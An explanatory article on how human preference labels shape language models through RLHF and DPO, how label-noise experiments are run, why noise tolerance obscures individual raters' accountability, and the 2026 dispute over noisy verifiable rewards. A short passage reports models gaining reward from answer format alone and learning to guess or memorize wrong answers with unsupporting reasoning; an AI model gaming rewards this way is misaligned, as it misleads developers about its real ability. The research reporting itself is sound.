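# Why robustness to label noise makes annotator accountability hard to measure

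## How do raters' labels reach a model, and what would it mean to hold a rater accountable?

Large language models first learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, which teaches them to continue a passage but not to answer helpfully or refuse a dangerous request. So developers add a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare the model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they preferred. Raters (also called annotators or labelers in research papers) record their choices as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer the rater preferred.

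Many of the labels are wrong, meaning that a more careful or more expert judge would have chosen the other answer. Researchers call these labels noise, and their share of a dataset its noise rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, deliberately corrupted labels and found that preference training still improved the model when 45% of them were wrong. This tolerance helps developers who buy labels in bulk. But if thousands of bad labels have little effect on the model, one rater's whole output, good or bad, may also have little effect, and then nobody can identify what that rater contributed.

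### From the rater's screen to the model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters at the AI company Anthropic compared replies. A rater chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the screen showed two possible replies, the rater picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The rater could also mark how strong the preference was. The researchers used that mark only to discard the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight, so a fairly confident choice and an emphatic one each contributed the same single bit to training.

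In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to a prompt to produce labels for the InstructGPT models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, which are not independent because they all come from the same ranking. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model (explained below) overfitted, so they kept the comparisons from each prompt together.

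To learn from these bits, training needs an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use. It sets the probability that the rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},\qquad g=r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2).$$

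Here $x$ is the prompt, the function $r^*$ gives each answer a hidden quality score, and $g$ is the gap between the two scores. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater picks a given answer depends only on the gap. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The formula therefore allows raters to pick the worse answer, mostly when the scores are close, but it can't represent differences between raters, since $r^*$ is the same function for everybody.

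The older route from label to model goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Call it $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The loss on one preference pair is

$$\ell_\phi=-\log\sigma(g_\phi),\qquad g_\phi=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ is the other one. Training picks $\phi$ to make the average loss over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as small as possible. If the reward model already scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the pair's loss is 0.31. Had the rater clicked the other answer, it would be 1.31.

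The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. This step uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts that no rater had labeled, so a rater's label could affect the finished model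 only through its effect on $\phi$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),$$

in which $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. So it cancels, and the language model itself can supply the score:

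$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

An answer scores high if the model now gives it a higher probability than it did before this stage. The DPO loss on one pair is the reward-model loss with this score put in,

$$\ell_\theta=-\log\sigma(\hat g_\theta),\qquad \hat g_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l),$$

and training adjusts $\theta$ to make its average over $\mathcal{D}$ as small as possible.

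Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, in proportion to the weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is about 0.05 if the model already favors the rater's choice by 3 points, and about 0.95 if it favors the other answer by 3 points. A rater who agrees with what the model has already learned from other raters therefore changes it very little. Labels that contradict the other raters have a much larger effect, until the other raters' labels on similar prompts move the model back.

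### Where the rater's identity gets lost

Both losses take in only triples $(x,y_w,y_l)$. A developer could store rater IDs beside the triples, but training would not use them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard methods also train on a pair that raters split 3 to 2 exactly as they train on a unanimous one. Often only one person labels a pair, so no disagreement is recorded. The public dataset MultiPref has four labels on each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random to imitate typical data collection.

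Pooling datasets also makes labels harder to trace to individual raters. The Skywork preference collection, one of the datasets in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), contains 77,000 pairs selected from other people's public data, so its labels come from separate projects. Some labels come from AI instead of people. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, note that developers frequently use AI labels alongside human ones or instead of them.

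Huang and colleagues wanted to estimate how reliable each rater was, and found that many open preference datasets don't include rater IDs. MultiPref has them, but HelpSteer2, another popular dataset, doesn't, so they used each label's position in the record as a substitute. Everyone whose label was in the third slot, for example, was treated as the same rater. The substitutes did improve training, but the resulting reliability scores describe slots, so they can't be used to praise or dismiss a person. Outsiders can't find out who the raters were, though the company that paid them presumably knows.

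How much of a dataset is one rater, anyway? It varies enormously.

- **Anthropic's 2022 data.** Roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when Bai and colleagues picked out the most prolific. The finished collection holds about 162,000 comparisons. If the proportion held throughout, each of the 20 made around 6,500 of them, or 4% of the total.
- **WebGPT.** Nakano and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, who trained a model to answer questions with the help of a web browser, had 56 contractors. The top five supplied about half the data.
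- **Community Alignment.** Here the work was spread thin. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters in five countries took part and the median rater made 67 comparisons. An average rater's share is below 0.03%. There was still a long tail: the busiest person finished 249 conversations, against a median of 26.

The question "did this rater change the model?" therefore means something quite different for one of WebGPT's top five raters than for a typical participant in Community Alignment.

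### What makes a label wrong

Nobody can call a label noisy without a reference judgement to hold it against, and the right reference depends on what went wrong.

Sometimes a rater misreads an answer, gets tired, or hits the wrong button. The "correct" label is then the one the same rater would choose on a careful second look. These slips don't consistently favor any particular answer, so asking the rater again, or asking several people, mostly averages them out.

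Bias doesn't wash out that way. A rater who always favors the longer answer, or the more flattering one, will favor it again on the second look, and if many raters share the habit then a majority vote will confirm it. "Correct" here means the choice the stated criterion supports once length or flattery no longer sways the rater. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, went looking for these two biases in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Of 100 labels that their method flagged as suspicious, human reviewers judged 47 to be mislabeled. (That is the hit rate among suspects. The noise rate of the whole dataset could be much lower.)

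Sometimes two careful raters disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater can be consistent, yet a pair of answers has no single correct label unless someone with the authority to define the word does so. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already written that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two answers were similar. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref.

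In practice the categories are hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters have no opinion about a pair and choose only because the task requires an answer, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In the two datasets they examined, this inconsistency was skewed in particular directions rather than random. For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

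Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students judge the same answers twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between two. Students' choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores 60% of the time. When two different students chose between the same two answers, they agreed 59% of the time. Some of the students' inconsistency with themselves must come from the change of format, but it's still a reason not to treat one click as a rater's settled view.

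The most quoted range for label noise comes from Gao and colleagues, who compiled measurements from earlier work and reported that 19 to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on the chat benchmark MT-Bench are noisy. The original figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how often raters agreed with each other. Their 58 raters were mostly graduate students, whom they considered experts. Two of these raters agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when ties counted. Subtracting from 100 gives 19 and 37. The range is therefore a rate of disagreement between skilled raters, and nobody checked their labels against a correct answer.

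The disagreement rate between two raters overstates their individual error rate if their errors are independent. Suppose each rater picks the wrong one of two answers with probability $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 0.19 then gives $e\approx 0.11$. But if the raters share a bias, they agree on wrong answers, and their true error rate could be far higher than 11%.

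| Who disagreed with whom | Material | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and rater | MT-Bench, ties left out | 19% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Rater and rater | MT-Bench, ties counted | 37% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Rater and rater | InstructGPT comparisons | 27% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Rater and researcher | Anthropic's 2022 data | 37% | Bai and colleagues |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that raters on an OpenAI summarization project matched the researchers' choices about 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from roughly 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85%. The researchers also matched one another only 73% of the time, so by this measure an average rater did as well as another researcher would have. Much of the 27% that might be counted as label noise must therefore come from the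 difficulty of the comparisons.

Machine labels are no cleaner than human ones. Gao and colleagues list noise rates of 22% for AI-generated labels on Reddit summaries and 21 to 27% for reward models on the same task.

### Taking one rater away

Whether the labels were any good is one matter. Whether they changed the model is another, and the natural way to define that is to imagine the model without them. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters after training on the full dataset, and $\theta_{-r}$ the parameters after training again without rater $r$'s labels. Pick some measurement $f$ of the model, such as its loss on a set of trusted test pairs. The leave-one-out effect of rater $r$ is

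$$\Delta_r = f(\theta_{-r})-f(\theta^*).$$

If $f$ is a loss and $\Delta_r$ is positive, the model got worse without the rater, so that rater's labels were helping. The same definition works for a single label. Computing $\Delta_r$ directly from the definition requires a new training run for each rater, or 3,603 runs for Community Alignment.

The influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Instead of deleting label $i$, imagine changing its weight in the training loss by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and ask how fast the trained parameters move. For an average loss over $n$ labels, Min and colleagues give the effect on $f$ as

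$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

$\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell_i$ is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. Multiplying the label's gradient by the inverse of $H$ converts it into a change in the parameters, and $\nabla_\theta f$ converts that into a change in $f$, the quantity being measured. So a label has a large influence when its gradient is large and points in a direction where the other data offer little resistance and to which $f$ is sensitive.

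Deleting a label means lowering its weight from $1/n$ to zero, or setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The estimated leave-one-out effect of one label is therefore $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$, and for a rater it is the sum over that rater's labels:

$$\Delta_r \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in r}\mathcal{I}_f(i).$$

When $f$ is a loss, a positive $\mathcal{I}_f(i)$ means that label $i$ is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the loss.

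As a toy case, suppose the "model" is just the average of 100 numbers, which is what minimizing half the squared error produces, and that one number lies 10 above the average. The influence function predicts that deleting that number lowers the average by $10/100=0.1$. The exact decrease is $10/99$, or about 0.101. The formula suits language models much less well, because its derivation assumes a loss with a single, smoothly curved minimum, and their loss doesn't have one.

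A rater's measured effect depends on the choice of $f$ and on which model the real one is compared with. A rater who likes brief answers may lower the loss on a test set of concise replies and raise it on a test set of detailed ones. The leave-one-out effect compares the real model with one trained without the rater's labeled pairs. To measure the effect of the rater's *mistakes*, the comparison should be with a model trained on the same pairs, correctly labeled, and that difference can be larger.

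### Three things accountability could mean

People who want raters to be accountable may want any of three things. They may want to know whether the labels were good, which they can check directly, for instance by slipping in pairs with known answers. They may want to know whether the labels changed the model, which is the leave-one-out effect. Or they may want someone to answer for what the model does by explaining it, fixing it, or perhaps losing pay over it.

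Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A careful rater whose labels match everyone else's can have almost no effect, while a careless rater who happened to get the only forty pairs about drug interactions can have a large one. A rater can also do good work that contributes to a bad outcome without deserving blame for it. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who preferred a helpful but risky answer during training was following the rules, so if the model later gives risky answers, questions about them should go to the people who set the priorities.

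That example also shows that "good label" has no fixed meaning. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers use raters in three different roles and rarely make clear which they intend.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A label is bad if the designers would have chosen a different one, and they may overrule it without further argument. Coyne says InstructGPT's raters had this role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

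When raters serve as evidence, they report on something that doesn't depend on the designers' opinion, such as whether a medication dose is right or what a community finds offensive. A label is bad if it is wrong about the fact or the community's view, so a designer who disagrees with a rater could be the one in error. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 project this way because its raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves. On that reading, the 37% disagreement between raters and researchers doesn't count against the raters, though it would under extension.

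In the remaining role, authority, raters act like a small legislature, drawn at random or so as to represent the public, and their choice counts because of who they are. Neither an answer key nor agreement with other raters can test such a label. Coyne asks only that it express a reasonable view of the question. Presumably it must also be the rater's own view, so a random click or an answer copied from a chatbot would still be a bad label, but an unpopular opinion would not. The instructions for Community Alignment, which asked raters for their "genuine opinions", fit this role, or that of evidence about what people prefer, better than they fit extension.

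The roles also affect who is responsible for the result. Coyne argues that under extension, responsibility stays entirely with the developer. Under evidence and authority, the developer shares some of it, because there is a reason not to interfere with the raters' judgements. Coyne thinks a company could abuse this by advertising its raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public while keeping control of the result, which would make it appear less responsible for harm than it is. Even when responsibility is shared, probably little of it falls on any one rater. In Coyne's account, authority belongs to a representative group, not to an individual rater.

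Raters often can't tell which role they are in. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that such an instruction leaves unclear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of those words. Coyne suspects that this confusion explains part of the low agreement between raters. If so, the people who wrote the instructions caused some of what researchers count as raters' noise.

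## How much label noise can preference-trained models tolerate?

Real preference datasets don't record which labels are correct, so researchers who want to know how much noise training can tolerate add the noise themselves. They treat one source of labels as correct, corrupt a known share of them, train a model on the result, and measure how much worse it performs.

### A curve that starts flat and ends steep

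Gao and colleagues ran an early controlled study of this kind on a model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. The researchers first trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. The small model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, the researchers grouped them at random into four pairs, and a simulated rater labeled each pair. After training the small model on those labels with DPO, the researchers used the reward model to compare its answers with those it gave before DPO, so a win rate of 50% means that training made no improvement.

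The three kinds of simulated rater did about the same harm at equal noise rates. The first flipped the correct label with the same probability for every pair. The second chose according to a Bradley-Terry formula, so it made most of its mistakes on pairs with similar scores. The third added a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two, as an imperfect reward model might.

Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of labels were wrong. At 50% the labels were random, and the win rate dropped below 50%, so training had made the model worse.

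Gao and colleagues wrote that performance can be "highly sensitive" to the noise rate, which is true at the steep end of this curve. It is also true that performance stays above 50% almost all the way to pure noise, which is what people are describing when they cite the study as evidence of robustness. A developer whose labels are 20% wrong is on the flat part of the curve, where correcting half of the errors would gain less than 10 points, while at 45% a small improvement in the labels would raise performance a lot.

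A majority vote shows the same pattern. Suppose 101 labels all bear on one point, such as whether a summary should mention the question the poster asked, and each label is wrong independently with the same probability. If that probability is 30%, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. At 40% it is right 98% of the time, at 45% only 84%, and at 50% half the time. Training resembles a vote in that labels on similar pairs push the model's parameters in similar directions. If a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, each wrong label cancels a right one, leaving a share $1-2\rho$, which is 40% of the labels when $\rho$ is 30% and 10% when $\rho$ is 45%.

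Gao and colleagues also tested remedies. Penalizing the model more heavily for departing from its starting point didn't help, and neither did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Discarding the pairs with the closest scores helped, even though it removed more than half of the data, but only for the two simulated raters whose mistakes were concentrated on those pairs. When errors are spread evenly across all pairs, this filter leaves the error rate unchanged. It also relied on the reward model that defined the correct labels, which real developers don't have.

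### Adding flips to human labels

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 dialogues with human preference labels. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, then used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the altered data. They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model scored the human-preferred answer higher.

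| Added flips | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63% |
| 10% | 62.27% |
| 20% | 61.28% |
| 30% | 58.54% |
| 40% | 55.23% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the 8.4-point fall removed more than 60% of the model's initial 13.6-point lead over guessing. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, with GPT-4 as judge, fell from 54.36% to 49.00%.

The top row is already a noisy baseline, as Wu and colleagues point out, because the original human labels contain errors. If a share $b$ of those labels is wrong and the experimenter flips a random share $f$, the signal left after wrong labels cancel correct ones is $(1-2b)(1-2f)$. With 20% original noise and 40% added flips, that leaves 0.12, the same as a clean dataset after 44% flips. The original noise also lowers the score in the top row, so the added flips look less harmful than they would have on perfect labels. The held-out pairs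 have noisy labels too, so even a perfect judge of quality would score below 100%.

### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong, the training loss can allow for it. Write $\ell(\hat g)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with score gap $\hat g$. Had the label gone the other way, the loss would be $\ell(-\hat g)$. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a mixture of the two called conservative DPO, or cDPO:

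$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(\hat g)+\rho\,\ell(-\hat g).$$

This loss is smallest when the model gives the labeled winner a probability of $1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, training moves the model toward 90% confidence in each label and lowers its confidence if it goes above that. This limits how thoroughly the model can memorize a wrong label, but also makes it underconfident about the right ones.

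Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the plus sign to a minus and rescaled:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(\hat g)-\rho\,\ell(-\hat g)}{1-2\rho}.$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. For example, if the model scores the better answer 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the wrong one. With a flip rate of $\rho=0.2$, the corrected loss is $-0.02$ with the correct label and 1.65 with the wrong one. The correct label appears 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is $0.8\times(-0.02)+0.2\times1.65\approx0.31$, which matches the ordinary loss on the correct label.

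To correct for noise, rDPO gives every label more weight than ordinary DPO does, by an extra $\rho/(1-2\rho)$. At 40% noise that adds 2 to a weight that could not exceed 1 before, and wrong labels get the same increase as right ones. The method therefore depends on having enough data for the effects of the wrong labels to cancel out. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, an upper bound on the error that grows with $1/(1-2\rho)$, so the same guarantee requires $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many labels as it would without noise. This is about 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. By this bound, a developer can compensate for random noise with more data, but the amount needed grows without limit as the noise approaches 50%.

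The correction worked almost perfectly on an easy task. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small, older model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. With 10,000 training pairs and 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO ended with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 and cDPO with 0.83. The corrected loss, rDPO, reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. However, the researchers gave rDPO the true flip rate, which a developer would have to estimate in practice. The benefit was much smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where Wu and colleagues found that rDPO raised preference accuracy only from 55.23% to 57.11% with 40% of the labels flipped.

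Wu and colleagues' own method doesn't need the flip rate as an input. It gives more weight to pairs whose labels agree more closely with the model's current predictions. This raised accuracy to 58.83% when 40% of the labels were flipped. But the method's win rate was higher with 40% flips (61.65%) than with none (56.67%). The win rate may be a noisy measurement, or it may reward something that the flips don't damage. Either possibility is a reason to be cautious about small differences in win rates throughout this literature.

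Hölder-DPO, another modified loss, goes further by letting the influence of an extreme wrong label fall to zero. All of these methods can protect the model without anyone learning which rater made the mistakes. The first two need only a single number for the whole dataset.

### Errors with a pattern

Annotators mislabel some pairs far more often than others because long or confusing answers are harder to judge. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a formula that computes a flip probability for each pair from the lengths of its answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how far apart the model scores the two answers. They flipped the label wherever this probability was high enough, and tuned the formula to flip between 10% and 40% of all pairs.

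Plain DPO performed badly with noisy labels, and its two scores diverged. The table shows results for Pythia-1B on two datasets. UltraFeedback consists of AI-labeled comparisons, and HH_Golden has an unusually wide gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers. The win rate is measured against the model before DPO.

| Flipped pairs | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
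|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.22% | 67.00% | 98.89% | 87.00% |
| 10% | 61.77% | 60.10% | 93.50% | 34.05% |
| 20% | 58.63% | 56.35% | 83.53% | 29.95% |
| 30% | 55.43% | 64.70% | 73.30% | 21.05% |
| 40% | 51.87% | 64.35% | 58.63% | 26.85% |

After training on HH_Golden with a tenth of the pairs flipped, the model still identified the better answer 93.5% of the time, yet on most prompts it wrote worse answers than before training. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, it could barely distinguish good answers from bad but still beat its starting point on 64% of prompts. Something other than the content of the labels must have improved those answers. The win rates also rise and fall without much order, so the collapse on HH_Golden is better read as a warning than as a reliable estimate of the harm from 10% noise. Among larger models, Mistral-7B also did worse than its starting point, winning only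 45.75% of comparisons with it after training on UltraFeedback with 20% flips, although Llama-3.1-8B won 62.90%.

Patterned flips have this effect, even though Gao and colleagues found that the kind of noise hardly mattered, because they can make every label for one kind of pair wrong. Two of Gao and colleagues' three simulated raters also erred more on some pairs than on others, but all three were more likely to choose the right answer than the wrong one for any given pair, as long as the overall noise rate stayed below 50%. Xu and colleagues' rule gave every pair of the selected kind the wrong label. The noise rate was 10% across the dataset but 100% within that group. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't cancel the errors, because none of the labels in that group would be correct.

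A pattern does give the developer something to work with. Xu and colleagues estimated a separate flip probability $\rho_i$ for each pair $i$ and trained on the loss

$$-\log\big[(1-\rho_i)\,\sigma(\hat g)+\rho_i\,\sigma(-\hat g)\big].$$

When $\rho_i$ is 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5 whatever the model does, so the pair drops out of training. Above 0.5, training reverses the label. With 40% flips on HH_Golden, this method kept accuracy at 98.83% and the win rate at 78.60%. The experiment favored the method because the flips followed measurable features and the method used some of them (only those based on length, to make the test harder). Errors from a rater who misunderstands a guideline may be unrelated to the length of an answer.

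### The 2026 dispute over wrong answer keys

The most active recent debate about noise concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use raters' preferences. The model attempts a maths problem or writes a program, and software compares the result with a stored answer or runs tests on it. In the most common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. Noise here means a wrong stored answer or a faulty check.

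Three papers from 2026 appear to contradict one another. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye) found small losses at moderate noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues) found that some models kept improving with 70% of the answers wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang) concluded that noise does serious damage.

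| Study | Model and task | Where the wrong rewards came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | Random reversals, drawn afresh each time | Within 1 point of clean training up to 20% noise; 2 points lower at 30%; a large drop from 40% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, maths and science | The model's own most frequent wrong answer | Gains persisted up to 70% noise |
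| Rahman and colleagues | Llama models on maths and science; Qwen on graph puzzles | The same | Worse from 50% noise |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | The model's own wrong answers, rechecked | Accuracy 1.5% lower at 10% noise and 9.8% lower at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Five larger models, database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of examples | Accuracy 5.7 to 12.1% lower |

The papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5% at 10% noise would be compatible with Plesner and colleagues' results, whose uncertainty range at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Rahman and colleagues say that Qwen "maintained gains" at 70% noise, meaning that it still improved on its starting point, which is a weaker claim than matching clean training.

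Part of the disagreement is about whether the labels treated as noise were actually wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of clean training on a standard maths test. Zhu and Kang checked a random 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the software failed to recognize a correct answer in a different format. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data. Training on the rest did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the requested box, which suggests that the earlier gains came partly from correct answers and partly from learning a format.

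Rahman and colleagues also built their wrong labels from answers that the model produced and the key rejected, so their labels could have the same flaw. If a sixth of the wrong labels were right, the true noise rate would be a little under 60%, not the nominal 70%. That wouldn't explain why Llama did so much worse than Qwen under the same procedure. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training, which included far more mathematics for Qwen. Llama fitted the wrong answers about as quickly as the right ones, often with reasoning that didn't support its conclusion, which looks like memorization. When the researchers trained a Llama model further on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and then on worked solutions, it learned even with 70% of labels wrong. The tolerable noise rate therefore depends on how much of the task the model already knows.

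The other big difference is whether errors persist. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model trained on a problem, so a problem with a reversed reward one time would probably have a correct one the next. Zhu and Kang trained their models on the same wrong answers in every pass through the data.

A theoretical paper helps to show why that matters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, consider a model that gives a bad answer to some problem with probability $b$, and a checker that sometimes errs. Let $J$ be the probability that the checker accepts a good answer minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. Under their simplified version of the training method, $b$ changes over time as

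$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from $J$ is positive, so its sign decides the outcome. If $J$ is above zero, bad answers die out, and noise only makes this slower. If $J$ is below zero, they take over. For a checker that reverses its verdict with probability $\rho$, $J$ is $1-2\rho$, the same quantity as in the majority vote and in rDPO. Rad and colleagues found the predicted turning point at $J=0$ when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to program.

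When a problem's stored answer is wrong, the checker never accepts a good answer to it. If the model sometimes produces the stored wrong answer, the checker accepts it, $J$ is negative, and training on that problem teaches the model the mistake. If the model never produces it, $J$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these "active" and "inactive" wrong labels in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* Inactive labels can still hurt performance when data are scarce. With 800 training problems, a Qwen model's average score on six maths tests was 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were inactive noise and 36.1% when half were.

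One of Zhu and Kang's results fits this account poorly. Training on random answers, such as arbitrary whole numbers, reduced accuracy below that of the untrained model. A model should rarely produce the arbitrary number used as a label, so most of those labels should have been inactive. Maybe the model's answer occasionally matched a random label by chance, and the resulting reward taught it to guess.

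A wrong label on one problem doesn't necessarily ruin the model, because the model can learn the same skills from other problems. Yang and colleagues noticed that early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on problems with wrong labels as on problems with right ones. Later, accuracy on the two groups diverged as the model began to fit the wrong labels.

### What carries over to human preferences

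The experiments on random errors gave surprisingly similar results. A 770-million-parameter summarization model trained with DPO and an 8-billion-parameter coding model trained on test results both lost little performance up to about 30% noise, but a lot from about 40%. The shared factor $1-2\rho$ makes it plausible that human preference labels behave similarly when their errors are independent.

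Preference training lacks two protections present in the answer-key experiments, though. First, a preference pair can't be inactive in Yang and colleagues' sense. Both answers are already there, and DPO raises the probability of whichever one the label favors, so every wrong label pushes the model the wrong way. Second, a rater's errors aren't redrawn. A mistaken click stays in the dataset through every pass, and a rater with a mistaken habit repeats it on new pairs. Zhu and Kang's database queries contain real human mistakes, so they match this situation more closely than Plesner and colleagues' random reversals, although the queries still have correct answers and many preference questions don't.

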